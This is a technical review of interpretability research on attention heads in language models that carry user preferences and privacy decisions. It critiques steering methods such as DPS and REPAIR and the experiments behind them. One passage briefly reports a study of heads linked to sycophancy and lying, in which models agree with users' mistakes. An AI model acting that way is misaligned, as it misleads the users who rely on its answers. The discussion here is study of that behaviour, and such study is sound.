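| Model and rules | Ablation | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, thresholds | Zero | −0.25; 49.4% | +0.29; 61.4% | 0.00; 57.6% |
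| 410M, thresholds | Mean | −0.34; 49.2% | +0.29; 62.0% | −0.17; 57.6% |
| 1B, remainders | Zero | −0.99; 31.2% | +0.21; 58.2% | −0.78; 38.6% |
| 1B, remainders | Mean | −0.40; 63.4% | +0.26; 56.4% | −0.25; 67.4% |

The roles predicted the direction of the change in log-probability in all six combinations, with both kinds of ablation. Zeroing the cancellers also raised accuracy every time, by 2.4 to 6.8 points, although the models were not much better than chance to begin with. In the 410M model, zeroing all 14 heads had no average effect on the log-probability because two substantial effects cancelled out, so someone who tested only the combined set might have concluded that these heads did nothing.

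In the 1B model, the effect of masking the writers depended on the replacement value. Zeroing them cut accuracy to 31.2 per cent, while replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4 per cent. The average log-probability fell in both cases. It can fall while accuracy rises because accuracy depends on how many answers flip, whereas the average log-probability also reflects how far each prediction moves.

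A ranking that ignores the direction of an effect can select more cancellers than writers. When Wang ranked heads by the size of their mean-ablation effect, the top 20 on the threshold rules included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers, counting all three models. The Preference Contribution Score avoids this problem because it keeps the sign of the effect, but probe accuracy doesn't show an effect's direction.

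A head's role also depends on the task. One group of heads classed as cancellers by the threshold rules supported correct answers when the 410M model had to give antonyms, and removing the group lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. A head that helps predict one user's headlines could likewise hinder another task.

### Tests on heads chosen for user information

Zhang and colleagues compared their preference heads with random sets of equal size, but only as part of Differential Preference Steering. They report that the random heads did worse, but they give no figures and don't say how many sets they drew or whether they matched them by layer. Kim and colleagues also compared their privacy heads with random sets of equal size, using separate test users, but they replaced or shifted the heads' outputs to change the model's behaviour rather than removing the heads. Gupta and colleagues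 ran a stronger group test for stated opinions, in which they patched eight heads together and compared them with eight random ones.

Zhang and colleagues say that masking preference heads disrupts personalised behaviour, but they don't report how much performance falls when they simply remove the whole set. They also don't report the same removal without a profile, a comparison of zero and mean ablation, or the effect of removal on unrelated abilities. They don't say whether they chose the heads and tested them on different examples.

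Most of this would be easy to add. Differential Preference Steering already runs the model with all its preference heads masked at every token it generates. Scoring the reference outputs with that masked model, once with the profile and once without, would show how much of the profile's benefit depends on those heads.

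## Changing outputs through the selected heads

If certain heads carry information about the user, strengthening them should personalise the output more than strengthening other heads. Two methods test this. Differential Preference Steering (DPS), from Zhang and colleagues, amplifies the effect of preference heads while the model generates text. REPAIR, from Kim and colleagues, overwrites or shifts the outputs of heads chosen for privacy decisions. Other researchers personalise output by editing whole layers without selecting heads, which provides a baseline for both methods.

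### Two passes for every token

For each new token, DPS runs the model twice on the same text: the prompt, including the profile, and everything the model has written so far. The first pass uses the intact model. The second masks the preference heads, those with the highest Preference Contribution Score (PCS). DPS then combines the two sets of logits:

$$\tilde{\ell} = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{full}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{masked}} = \ell_{\text{full}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{masked}})$$

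The difference in the last bracket is what the heads contribute to each token's logit, and DPS adds a further $\gamma$ times that amount. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose only two tokens are in contention and $\gamma$ is 0.5:

| | Logit of first token | Logit of second token | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads masked | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| Full model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
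| DPS | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.69 |

The heads raise the first token's logit by 0.4 and lower the second's by 0.2. DPS adds half of each effect again, which raises the first token's probability from 0.62 to 0.69. If the model always chose the most probable token, DPS would not change the choice here, because the first token was already more probable.

DPS amplifies everything the heads do, whether or not it concerns the user. If a head has a high PCS because it helps the model read the article, DPS makes the model rely more on the article.

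Amplification can also fail when the heads do carry the user's preferences. PCS measures only the effect of removing a head, whereas DPS amplifies the heads' contribution to $1+\gamma$ times its full strength, which may not improve predictions further. Suppose that in situations like the one in the table, the user picks the first token 62 per cent of the time. The average loss is then 0.663 for the full model, 0.707 with the heads masked and 0.673 with DPS. Both masking and amplifying the heads raise the loss because the full model was already giving the preference the right weight. DPS can lower the loss only where the model makes too little use of what the heads contribute.

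### Results on LaMP

Zhang and colleagues compared DPS with three other methods that contrast two sets of predictions. Context-aware decoding (CAD) contrasts predictions from the normal prompt with those from a prompt with weakened context. DoLa contrasts predictions from different layers. DeCoRe masks retrieval heads, which look up facts in the prompt. It differs from DPS mainly in which heads it masks.

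The table gives the DPS score first, then the best score among the other three. Higher is better except for product ratings, where the score is an average error. The Mistral results cover only the three writing tasks.

| Task and metric | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | **0.179**; 0.177 (DeCoRe) | 0.163; **0.164** (DoLa) | **0.154**; 0.136 (DoLa) |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.324; **0.401** (DeCoRe) | 0.407; **0.431** (DeCoRe) | 0.398; **0.438** (CAD) |
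| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | **0.339**; 0.337 (CAD) | 0.353; **0.359** (CAD) | **0.344**; 0.341 (DeCoRe) |
| Citations, accuracy | **0.636**; 0.624 (CAD) | **0.693**; 0.679 (DoLa) | – |
| Movie tags, accuracy | 0.461; **0.464** (DeCoRe) | **0.390**; 0.241 (DoLa) | – |
| Product ratings, MAE | 0.424; **0.420** (DoLa) | 0.328; **0.318** (CAD) | – |

Across all metrics, DPS comes first in 18 of 39 comparisons. It leads on all three headline metrics for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on citations for both models tested. On scholarly titles, it ranks last of the four methods on every metric for every model.

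The paper overstates some of these results. It says DPS has the lowest error on product ratings, but DoLa has a lower error in LLaMA-3-8B, and in Qwen2-7B DPS has the highest error of the four methods, by both MAE and RMSE. It also says DPS improves headlines and tweets in all the models. In Qwen2-7B, however, CAD does better than DPS on all three tweet metrics, and DoLa beats DPS on both ROUGE scores for headlines, although the table bolds the DPS scores as the best.

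The comparison with DeCoRe is the most relevant to the choice of heads. DPS does better on headlines, tweets and citations in every model tested. This is some evidence that preference heads are more useful for these tasks than heads chosen for looking up facts, but several of the margins are small, such as 0.002 on LLaMA headlines, and the tables give no measure of uncertainty. DeCoRe, which masks retrieval heads, does better on titles in all three models. This may be because the abstract supplies most of what a title needs, so strengthening the heads that look things up in it helps more.

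A more serious gap is that the tables omit plain decoding, in which the model writes with the profile in its prompt and no intervention. The largest gain for DPS is in movie tagging with Qwen2-7B, where its accuracy is 0.390 and the other three methods score between 0.185 and 0.241. Without a plain decoding result, readers can't tell whether DPS raised the accuracy or the other methods lowered it, and the same is true of every other row.

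Scores from another paper roughly indicate what an unmodified model can do. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaMA-3-8B with no user information and obtained a ROUGE-1 of 0.155 on headlines and 0.443 on scholarly titles. DPS scores above the first figure and far below the second. But the two papers used different users and prompts, and prompts can change these scores a lot. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues added retrieved examples of the user's titles, the title score fell to 0.227. The low DPS score on titles could therefore come from the profile in the prompt as much as from the steering.

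### Human and model judges

ROUGE barely measures style, so Zhang and colleagues also asked people to compare headlines. For each of 100 articles, annotators saw the user's profile, the article and two unlabelled headlines, one from DPS and one from CAD. They picked the one that better matched the profile while staying relevant, fluent and faithful to the article. By majority vote, DPS won 40 cases and CAD won 34. The other 26 were presumably ties.

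That difference could easily be due to chance. If the annotators had no real preference, a split of the 74 decided cases at least as uneven as 40 to 34 would occur in more than half of such experiments (exact two-sided test, $p \approx 0.56$). The data are compatible with a true win rate for DPS of about 43 to 65 per cent of decided cases. The study would have needed roughly 580 decided cases to establish a preference of the size observed.

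GPT-5.2 rated the two methods' headlines from 1 to 5 and preferred DPS on every criterion:

| Criterion | CAD | DPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.97 | 4.45 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | 4.51 | 4.83 | 0.32 |
| Preference alignment | 3.63 | 3.93 | 0.30 |
| Style | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.29 |
| Factuality | 4.08 | 4.21 | 0.13 |

Relevance improved the most, and fluency improved about as much as style and alignment. If DPS mainly strengthened the influence of the user's preferences, style and alignment should have improved the most. The ratings look more like a general improvement in quality over CAD, as we would expect if many of the selected heads help the model read the article and write well. CAD is also a weak baseline on this task, with the lowest headline ROUGE-1 of the four methods in two of the three models.

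### Random heads, and a stricter comparison

Zhang and colleagues also ran DPS with two random controls, but they publish no scores for either. Random sets of heads "consistently" lowered performance across tasks, and random masking patterns of equal sparsity gave unstable results. The paper's figure shows importance concentrated in a few cells for the preference heads and scattered for the random controls. Random selections look scattered by construction, so the figure is not evidence of how well they worked.

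The missing scores could partly replace the missing baseline. Masking a few random heads usually leaves the difference between the full and masked logits close to zero, so DPS with random heads is close to plain decoding. If the selected heads do beat random ones on every task, DPS probably improves on plain decoding too, even on titles.

A random control still can't single out the effects of the user, but the contrast in an existing method does. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, describe it as an influence vector:

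$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell(x, u) + \lambda\,\big[\ell(x, u) - \ell(x, \varnothing)\big]$$

This is the DPS formula, except that the second pass removes the user's history from the prompt and leaves all the heads in place. In their tests with Qwen3-8B on film and television reviews, METEOR was 0.191 with no history, 0.209 with two of the user's past reviews in the prompt (the plain-decoding baseline), and 0.217 when the influence vector amplified the effect of those reviews. Most of the gain therefore came from putting the reviews in the prompt.

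Comparing the two brackets token by token would test preference heads directly. If the heads carry most of the user's information, masking them and deleting the profile should change the logits in similar ways. If masking also lowers the logits of words from the article while deleting the profile doesn't, the heads have other functions too. Running DPS with another user's profile in the prompt would be a further check.

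Zhang and colleagues warn that DPS may exaggerate narrow habits when a profile is noisy or unrepresentative. For example, if a journalist's retrieved headlines all happened to be lists, DPS could turn every new headline into a list.

### What the second pass costs

Zhang and colleagues estimate that when LLaMA-3-8B generates 32 tokens, DPS adds 6 per cent to the computation with a 512-token prompt, 3 per cent with 1,024 tokens and 2 per cent with 2,048. The overhead is small because reading the prompt takes most of the computation, and only the generated tokens need a second pass.

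The extra computation grows with the length of the output. By the same estimates, a 1,000-token answer to a 1,024-token prompt would take about 50 per cent more computation than ordinary decoding. Masking the heads while the model processes the profile would also add computation, nearly doubling the total, because the masked model would then need its own pass over the prompt.

### Patching for refusal, steering for disclosure

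REPAIR changes the heads' outputs directly. Kim and colleagues select the 10 to 50 heads whose probes best separate the three states in P3Bench, disclosure and the two kinds of refusal. REPAIR then works as follows:

1. Before use, run the model on calibration examples with the correct answer appended, record each selected head's output at the last token, and average these outputs for each state.
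2. For a new question, let a probe on each selected head predict the state, and take a majority vote.
3. While the model writes, edit the selected heads' outputs according to the result.

With $\mu_s$ for a head's average output in state $s$, the edit is:

$$h' = \begin{cases} \mu_{s} & \text{if the vote is for either kind of refusal} \\ h + \alpha\,\dfrac{\mu_{\text{disclose}} - \mu_{\text{refuse}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{disclose}} - \mu_{\text{refuse}} \rVert} & \text{if the vote is for disclosure} \end{cases}$$

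Here $\mu_{\text{refuse}}$ is the mean of the two refusal averages and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The first line is a form of activation patching that uses an average over many examples as the replacement, instead of the output from one other run. Every refusal uses the same sentence, so overwriting the head's output loses nothing. A disclosure must contain a particular phone number or allergy, which overwriting could erase, so REPAIR only pushes the head's output toward disclosure.

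The results support this reasoning. When REPAIR steered disclosures under the policy that permits health details, Qwen2.5-3B omitted 31 per cent of the details it should have given. When REPAIR patched them instead, the model omitted 85 per cent.

Kim and colleagues combine two error rates into one score, the policy error distance. Over-refusal is the share of permitted details the model fails to give, and over-sharing is the share of required refusals it fails to make. The distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, so 0 means no errors of either kind. They compare REPAIR with plain prompting, step-by-step reasoning and two other steering methods, in three models under four policies. REPAIR has the lowest distance in 11 of the 12 settings. In Gemma-3-4B, under the policy that permits contact details, it reduces the distance from 55.6 with prompting to 7.7.

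The exception is Qwen2.5-7B under the strictest policy, which permits only the name. Asking the model to reason step by step gave an error distance of 22.7, against 33.0 for REPAIR. But the two methods made opposite mistakes. With step-by-step reasoning, the model shared 22 per cent of the details it should have withheld, compared with 1.5 per cent under REPAIR. The distance weights oversharing and undersharing equally, but a user who chose the strictest policy would probably consider oversharing worse.

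### Did REPAIR need those heads?

For Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the random heads' improvement over prompting as a share of REPAIR's.

| Policy | Prompting | Random heads | Selected heads | Share of gain from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 74.2 | 56.5 | 33.0 | 43% |
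| Contact-Open | 75.7 | 54.4 | 19.0 | 38% |
| Health-Open | 42.1 | 31.7 | 27.7 | 72% |
| Preference-Open | 59.0 | 53.2 | 24.5 | 17% |

The selected heads do better than random heads under every policy, and under Contact-Open the gap is too large to be due to chance. Judging by the published rates, about 238 test questions under that policy required an answer. The model failed to answer 129 of them with random heads and 45 with the selected ones. Under Health-Open, random heads produce almost three quarters of the improvement that the selected heads do, although Kim and colleagues describe the benefit of random heads as marginal.

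The control also does not show why the selected heads do better, because REPAIR uses them twice. It takes a vote among them to decide what the model should do, then edits them to push the model to do it. In the control, random heads fill both roles. They may be worse places to intervene, or their vote may be wrong more often, so that REPAIR pushes the model the wrong way. The selected heads' vote is right for 97 per cent of questions under Contact-Open, but the paper gives no such figure for random heads. Letting the selected heads vote and then editing random ones would separate the two explanations.

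Much of REPAIR's success may come from the vote's classification, since a simple program that took that result and printed either the detail or a refusal would comply about as well. Good compliance therefore doesn't show that the unmodified model uses these heads to apply the user's policy.

### Heads against whole layers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether heads are a better target than whole layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the residual stream and the output of an MLP block are each 16 times as wide as one head's output, so they compared editing 16 heads with editing one layer's residual stream or MLP output. They chose the best target of each type on the calibration set.

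| Policy | Prompting | Residual stream, one layer | MLP output, one layer | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 71.1 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 50.5 |
| Contact-Open | 77.7 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| Health-Open | 58.8 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| Preference-Open | 34.3 | 29.9 | 26.7 | 22.1 |

Patching the heads works better in every comparison, but the two edits differ in more than location, even though they have equal width. The 16 heads can come from several layers and are the best of 576 candidates, whereas the single layer is the best of 36. Patching the residual stream is also much more drastic because it replaces everything the model has computed at that position, including information about which words it has just written. Patching 16 heads leaves the rest of the stream alone. The comparison shows that this method works better with a scattered set of small edits than with one large edit,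 but it doesn't show whether the information itself is located in the heads.

The arithmetic of the attention block explains why. A head's output enters the residual stream through its own block of the output matrix, so adding a vector $\delta$ to head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is the same as adding

$$\delta\,W^O_{\ell,i}$$

to the stream at that point. Steering through a head is therefore a restricted form of steering the stream: in Qwen2.5-7B, one head can reach at most 128 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. When a researcher supplies $\delta$, success shows that later layers respond to that direction. The head may never produce it on its own. This would also explain why random heads recover part of REPAIR's benefit, since a set of them can usually push the stream at least partly in a useful direction.

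DPS is more informative in this respect, because it supplies no vector from outside and can only amplify what the heads already write.

### Personalising without choosing heads

Methods that ignore heads also work, which suggests that user information can be steered through more than a few heads. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes StyleVector, a method that stores a single vector for each user. For every item in the user's history, GPT-3.5 writes a generic answer to the same input. StyleVector subtracts the activations for the generic text from those for the user's own text, averages the differences, and adds the result to one layer's residual stream at each generated token.

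With Llama-2-7B-chat and no history in the prompt, adding the vector raised ROUGE-L from 0.109 to 0.137 on scholarly titles and from 0.251 to 0.283 on tweets. The score for headlines barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.041. Subtracting the vector lowered scores below those of the unmodified model.

One example shows the vector affecting style. A user's past headlines often had a colon followed by "tips for" or "what parents need to know". For an article on internet safety, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". After the researchers had GPT remove the colons from the old headlines and recomputed the vector, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". This test comes close to changing one attribute while holding the others fixed, which studies of attention heads with real profiles have not done.

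Part of the vector may be common to all users, though. It contrasts a person's writing with GPT-3.5's, so it presumably includes whatever distinguishes human titles from generated ones. In a related measurement, *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B's residual stream with and without each user's history in the prompt. Adding the history caused a large shift in the same direction for all users, with smaller differences between individuals. Random text of the same length shifted the stream much less.

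The PerFit method therefore trains one shift on all users' data and a second for each user. On movie tagging, the shared shift alone gave an accuracy of 0.466, and adding the user-specific shift raised it to 0.630. On headlines, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.189 to 0.207.

Liu and colleagues also include the closest thing to a direct comparison between heads and layers on user profiles. LoFiT, an earlier method, selects 32 attention heads and trains a vector to add to each one. They applied LoFiT only in the per-user stage, so it is fairest to compare it with the version of PerFit without the shared stage.

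| Method | What it edits | News categories, accuracy | Movie tags, accuracy | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 32 heads | 0.758 | 0.566 | **0.199** | 0.272 |
| PerFit, per-user stage only | Residual stream in two or three layers | **0.803** | **0.620** | 0.194 | **0.483** |

Editing the stream works better on three of the four tasks, by a wide margin on tweets, while editing heads works slightly better on headlines. LoFiT took too long to finish on product ratings and scholarly titles. The methods also differ in other ways, including how they train their vectors, so the results don't establish which target is better in general, but they do show that REPAIR's advantage for heads doesn't carry over to every kind of personalisation.

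GLASS, a method from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, extends whole-layer steering by adding a vector for the user's overall style at one layer and another for the current type of request at a second layer. In LLaMA-3-8B it raised ROUGE-1 from 0.155 to 0.187 on headlines and from 0.443 to 0.488 on titles, while StyleVector scored 0.173 and 0.451 in the same tests. Steering can therefore improve titles, the task on which DPS scores below every competing method, without selecting individual heads.

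The layer where steering works best is also a poor guide to where the model keeps user information. StyleVector and PerFit were both tested on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with 32 layers, but StyleVector was most effective from about layer 15 onwards, while PerFit did best around layers 5 to 10 and got steadily worse in later ones. The methods intervene differently. StyleVector adds a fixed difference to the tokens being written, while PerFit trains its shift and applies it to tokens in the prompt, so an earlier edit leaves more layers that can use it. Probes could distinguish users' own texts from generic ones at every layer, with an AUROC always above 0.85.

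## How performance changes with the number of heads

Differential Preference Steering (DPS) and REPAIR both require the researcher to choose how many heads to act on. Zhang et al. and Kim et al. each varied this number and plotted the results. Zhang et al. concluded from their curve that a limited subset of heads carries the signals behind personalisation. Whether such a curve can support that conclusion depends on what it means for personalisation to "need" a certain number of heads.

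### Three ways to count

The removal number is the fewest heads whose removal eliminates personalisation. The sufficient number is the fewest heads that can produce personalisation when every other head behaves as it would with no profile or with another user's profile. The best-scoring number is how many heads a steering method should act on for the best results.

The number of heads that must be removed to block user-specific information, the number sufficient to carry it, and the number that works best for steering can differ a lot in the same model. Suppose information about the user can reach the answer by five separate routes, each a chain of two heads, and any one route is enough. Blocking every route requires removing one head from each, so the removal number is five. The sufficient number is two, the number of heads in a single route. Ten heads take part in total, and a steering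 method might work best with all ten or with only the strongest.

Experiments on stated opinions mostly measure the removal number. Chen and colleagues zeroed opinion heads cumulatively, which stopped most of the agreement with users' mistakes after fewer removals in Llama-3.1-8B than in Mistral-7B or Gemma-2-9B. They also patched heads cumulatively, replacing their outputs with those from the run without an opinion. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) classes this kind of patching as a test of sufficiency, presumably because the replacement outputs are enough to restore the original answer. For locating the opinion, though, it is another form of removal, because it takes the opinion out of the patched heads and leaves it in the rest.

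Measuring how many heads are enough requires copying activations from the run with the opinion into the run without it. Swapping activations between two users also works, because the patch replaces the first user's information with the second's. Robbani's survey experiment is a rough example. Patching one head had no significant effect, but patching its whole layer sometimes did.

To find how many heads are sufficient to carry a user profile, a researcher could run the model with the right profile, keep the outputs of the top $K$ heads, and replace every other head's output with its output from a run with another user's profile. The sufficient number would be the smallest $K$ that preserved most of the profile's benefit. The sweeps by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues show only which number of heads scored best.

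The effect of removing heads also depends on how they are removed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* examined 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1.1 per cent of its 5,120, that appeared to play a part in both sycophancy and lying. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the rate of sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. But projection ablation, which removes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, raised the rate by 10.5 points, a significant effect. Patching the same heads also had a significant effect.

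The paper's explanation is that redundant pathways in a model of this size make up for the loss of so few heads. That may be right, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result runs from −10 to +17 points, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the one from projection ablation. Chen and colleagues also suspect that these heads track whether the user is right rather than what the user believes.

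### The sweep over preference heads

Zhang and colleagues ran DPS with increasing numbers of heads ($K$), adding them in order of their Preference Contribution Score (PCS). Accuracy and F1 rose quickly as $K$ increased from small values, levelled off at a moderate $K$ and changed little over a wide range. They conclude that a compact set of heads drives personalisation and that $K$ does not need precise tuning.

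Zhang and colleagues never give a number for $K$ in the text, either for the sweep or for the main results. They say only that $K$ is small relative to the total, which could mean ten heads or fifty (1 or 5 per cent of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B). It is also unclear whether performance falls when $K$ is large, because they describe a plateau but also mention a peak at a moderate $K$ and say that too many heads add noise.

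The sweep covers only accuracy and F1, so it doesn't show how many heads work best for headlines, titles or tweets, where a user's style should matter most.

At $K = 0$, DPS masks nothing, so its two passes give identical logits and it reduces to plain decoding. A sweep that started there would supply the baseline missing from the main tables. If every head were masked, the second pass would predict the next token from the current one alone, and DPS would amplify everything the context contributes, including the article and the instruction as well as the profile. As $K$ grows, the contrast must therefore become less specific to the user, even if accuracy stays level.

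### The sweep over privacy heads

Kim and colleagues varied $k$, the number of heads that REPAIR uses, in Qwen2.5-3B under two policies. Under Privacy-Max, which permits only the user's name, over-refusal and over-sharing both fell until $k$ reached 20, where the policy error distance was lowest. Above 20, over-refusal rose sharply. Under Preference-Open, which permits seven fields, over-refusal kept falling as $k$ increased, while over-sharing stayed roughly level.

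Kim and colleagues think that editing too many heads pushes the model towards refusing. But their scoring program counts any output that is neither a clean answer nor a clean refusal as an error, so a garbled name counts as over-refusal when the model should give the user's name. Some of the rise in over-refusal could therefore come from garbled answers. The vote may also get worse as $k$ grows, because the $k$ heads being edited also cast the vote. Varying the number of voters while editing a fixed set of 20 heads, and then varying the number of edited heads with the voters fixed, would separate the effects of voting and editing.

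The number of heads $k$ and the steering strength $\alpha$ were chosen on the calibration set. The table gives both, along with $k$ as a share of all the model's heads.

| Model | Heads in all | Privacy-Max | Contact-Open | Health-Open | Preference-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 20 (3.5%), α = 5 | 30 (5.2%), α = 2 | 50 (8.7%), α = 5 | 50 (8.7%), α = 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 10 (1.3%), α = 10 | 30 (3.8%), α = 5 | 30 (3.8%), α = 5 | 30 (3.8%), α = 5 |
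| Gemma-3-4B | 272 | 10 (3.7%), α = 2 | 20 (7.4%), α = 5 | 50 (18.4%), α = 1 | 50 (18.4%), α = 1.5 |

The shares vary by a factor of 14, and in Gemma-3-4B two of the policies use nearly a fifth of all heads, which is hard to call sparse. The policies permit one, three, eleven and seven fields respectively, and in all three models the chosen $k$ never falls as the number of permitted fields rises. Policies that allow more kinds of disclosure may draw on more heads, but four policies and a few distinct values of $k$ are only weak evidence of this. Kim and colleagues don't list the values they tried, so if 50 was the largest, the best number could be higher in the four settings that use it.

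### Why a curve flattens

When heads are ranked by effect, the performance curve tends to flatten because the heads with the largest effects come first. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early example from 2019, in which Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed very little.

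The performance curve can flatten as heads are added even when the top heads don't account for nearly all of the total effect. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads whose effects add up. If each head has half the effect of the one ranked above it, the top five provide 97 per cent of the total. If the head at rank $n$ instead has $1/n$ of the top head's effect, the curve still flattens visibly, because the hundredth head adds only a hundredth as much as the first. But the top ten provide just 39 per cent of the total, and the top hundred 69 per cent.

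Accuracy can also level off while further heads still carry information about the user. Amplifying a head changes the accuracy of movie tagging only if it changes which tag the model ranks highest. Once "comedy" has overtaken "romance", raising its probability further has no effect on accuracy. A plateau may therefore mean that few answers are left to change. Plotting the log-probability of the user's tag would show whether the further heads still contribute.

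### Why a curve turns down

If $K$ is large enough, the top-$K$ set will include heads with negative PCS, which counteract the other heads. DPS amplifies these heads too, so performance can fall.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) shows that a few attention heads can strongly affect hallucination in models that process both images and text. In five such models, it separated heads that drive hallucination from heads that resist it. On 500 held-out examples, suppressing the driving heads reduced hallucination and suppressing the resisting heads increased it. Suppressing both groups gave a rate between those two, often close to or above the intact model's, although the resisting heads had less total importance. Suppressing random sets of heads of the same size had little effect.

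Izawa and colleagues saw a similar decline when they steered larger sets of heads towards a persona. They scored each set by the highest average trait rating, out of 100, that it reached while the text stayed coherent. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering the three style modulation heads gave a score of 60.7. Including heads whose output points against the persona lowered the score to 41.1, and steering the whole attention output gave 28.9. They tried a range of steering strengths in each case, so an unsuitable strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

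Masking many heads also damages the model's general command of language. In DPS, this damage affects the second pass, so the difference between the passes increasingly reflects grammar and subject matter. The result need not be a collapse. If masking were so destructive that the second pass gave every token the same logit $c$, the formula would become:

$$\tilde{\ell} = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{full}} - \gamma c$$

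Subtracting a constant from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and multiplying the logits by $1+\gamma$ only makes likely tokens more likely, so a model that always picks the most probable token would write the same text with or without DPS. Performance at a very large $K$ could therefore move back towards that of plain decoding, and the curve would look stable even though DPS was no longer amplifying anything specific to the user. REPAIR isn't protected in this way, because it edits the pass that writes the answer.

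### Number and strength

The best $K$ also depends on how strongly the method acts on each head. DPS adds $\gamma$ times the heads' joint contribution to the logits. Suppose the top ten heads raise the logit of "comedy" by 1.0 and the next twenty raise it by 0.5 more. With $\gamma = 0.5$, DPS adds 0.50 with ten heads and 0.75 with thirty. But ten heads with $\gamma = 0.75$ would also add 0.75. So if thirty heads score better than ten at a fixed $\gamma$, the extra heads may contain useful information, or $\gamma$ may have been too low for ten.

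To tell these apart, a researcher has to retune $\gamma$ for each $K$, on data kept separate from the test examples. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did this. The published version of their paper lists $\gamma$ among the settings whose effects they examined, but gives no results for it.

REPAIR pushes each edited head towards disclosure by a length $\alpha$, so the combined push across $k$ heads has length $\alpha\sqrt{k}$. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is 31.6 for ten heads with $\alpha = 10$ and 27.4 for thirty heads with $\alpha = 5$. These lengths are similar, as would be expected if the combined push mattered more than the number of heads. In the other two models, however, the combined push differs between policies by a factor of more than three, so it cannot fully explain the choice of $k$.

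### The best heads and the best set

Adding heads to a set in order of their individual scores does not always produce the best set of each size. Suppose removing head A raises the loss by 0.30, removing B raises it by 0.28 and removing C raises it by 0.15. If A and B are steps in the same computation, removing both might raise the loss by only 0.31, while removing A and C raises it by 0.45. The ranking would still choose A and B first. A plot of the loss against the number of heads removed can therefore level off at B and rise again at C.

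The smallest $K$ that achieves a given effect on such a curve is thus an upper limit on the number of heads required, since a better-chosen set might be smaller. Checking every set is infeasible, as LLaMA-3-8B has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten heads. A practical alternative is to build the set one head at a time, always adding the one whose removal has the largest effect given those already removed. For ten heads, this takes about 10,200 passes per example, ten times as many as PCS. This method would pick C second in the example above, but it could still miss a pair of heads that back each other up completely.

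Choosing $K$ at the highest point of a noisy curve is another source of error. If several values perform equally well, luck partly decides which one scores highest, and that score will be slightly too high. Kim and colleagues avoided this by choosing $K$ on calibration data and reporting results on other users.

### Adding random sets to the curve

A flat curve could mean that a few strong heads carry the user information, so adding more makes no difference, or that many heads carry similar information, so any sizeable group provides enough. The ranked heads give the same curve in both cases, but randomly chosen sets of heads would distinguish them, as the invented accuracies below show.

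| Heads amplified | Ranked heads | Random heads, if a few heads carry the information | Random heads, if many heads carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

If only ten of 1,024 heads matter, a random set of 100 contains one of them on average, so the curve for randomly chosen heads should barely rise. If hundreds of heads are interchangeable, that curve should soon reach the one for ranked heads. Zhang and colleagues report that random heads did worse, but they don't describe a random curve across values of $K$. Kim and colleagues tested random heads only at the chosen $k$, and they did so in Qwen2.5-7B, not in the 3B model they used for their sweep over $k$.

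Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, ran a sweep of this kind, though not on user information. They gave 142 people and 46 language models questions about everyday situations, such as where a painting lies in relation to someone who has turned around. They then patched each head to see what it responded to. Some heads responded more to changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain", and others to changes in the relation that determines it, such as replacing "north" with "south".

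Studdiford and Lupyan zeroed the top $k$ heads of each kind, for every $k$ from zero to half of all heads, and compared the results with those from zeroing five random sets of each size. In Gemma-4-12B, removing the heads that respond to details weakened the match between the model's answers and people's even when $k$ was small. Removing random heads did less damage, and removing the heads that respond to the relation did the least. They could therefore attribute the early drop to the particular heads removed rather than to the number removed.

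Their random sets have two weaknesses that a study of user profiles should avoid. First, they drew the random heads from those in neither ranked set, so each increase of one in $k$ shrinks the pool by two, and once $k$ passes a third of all heads, fewer than $k$ remain. Second, they ranked heads by the difference between the two kinds of response and took the ranked sets from opposite ends, which left the middle of the ranking as the pool. That pool includes any heads in which both responses are strong and equal, which could explain why removing random heads did more harm than removing the heads that respond to the relation.

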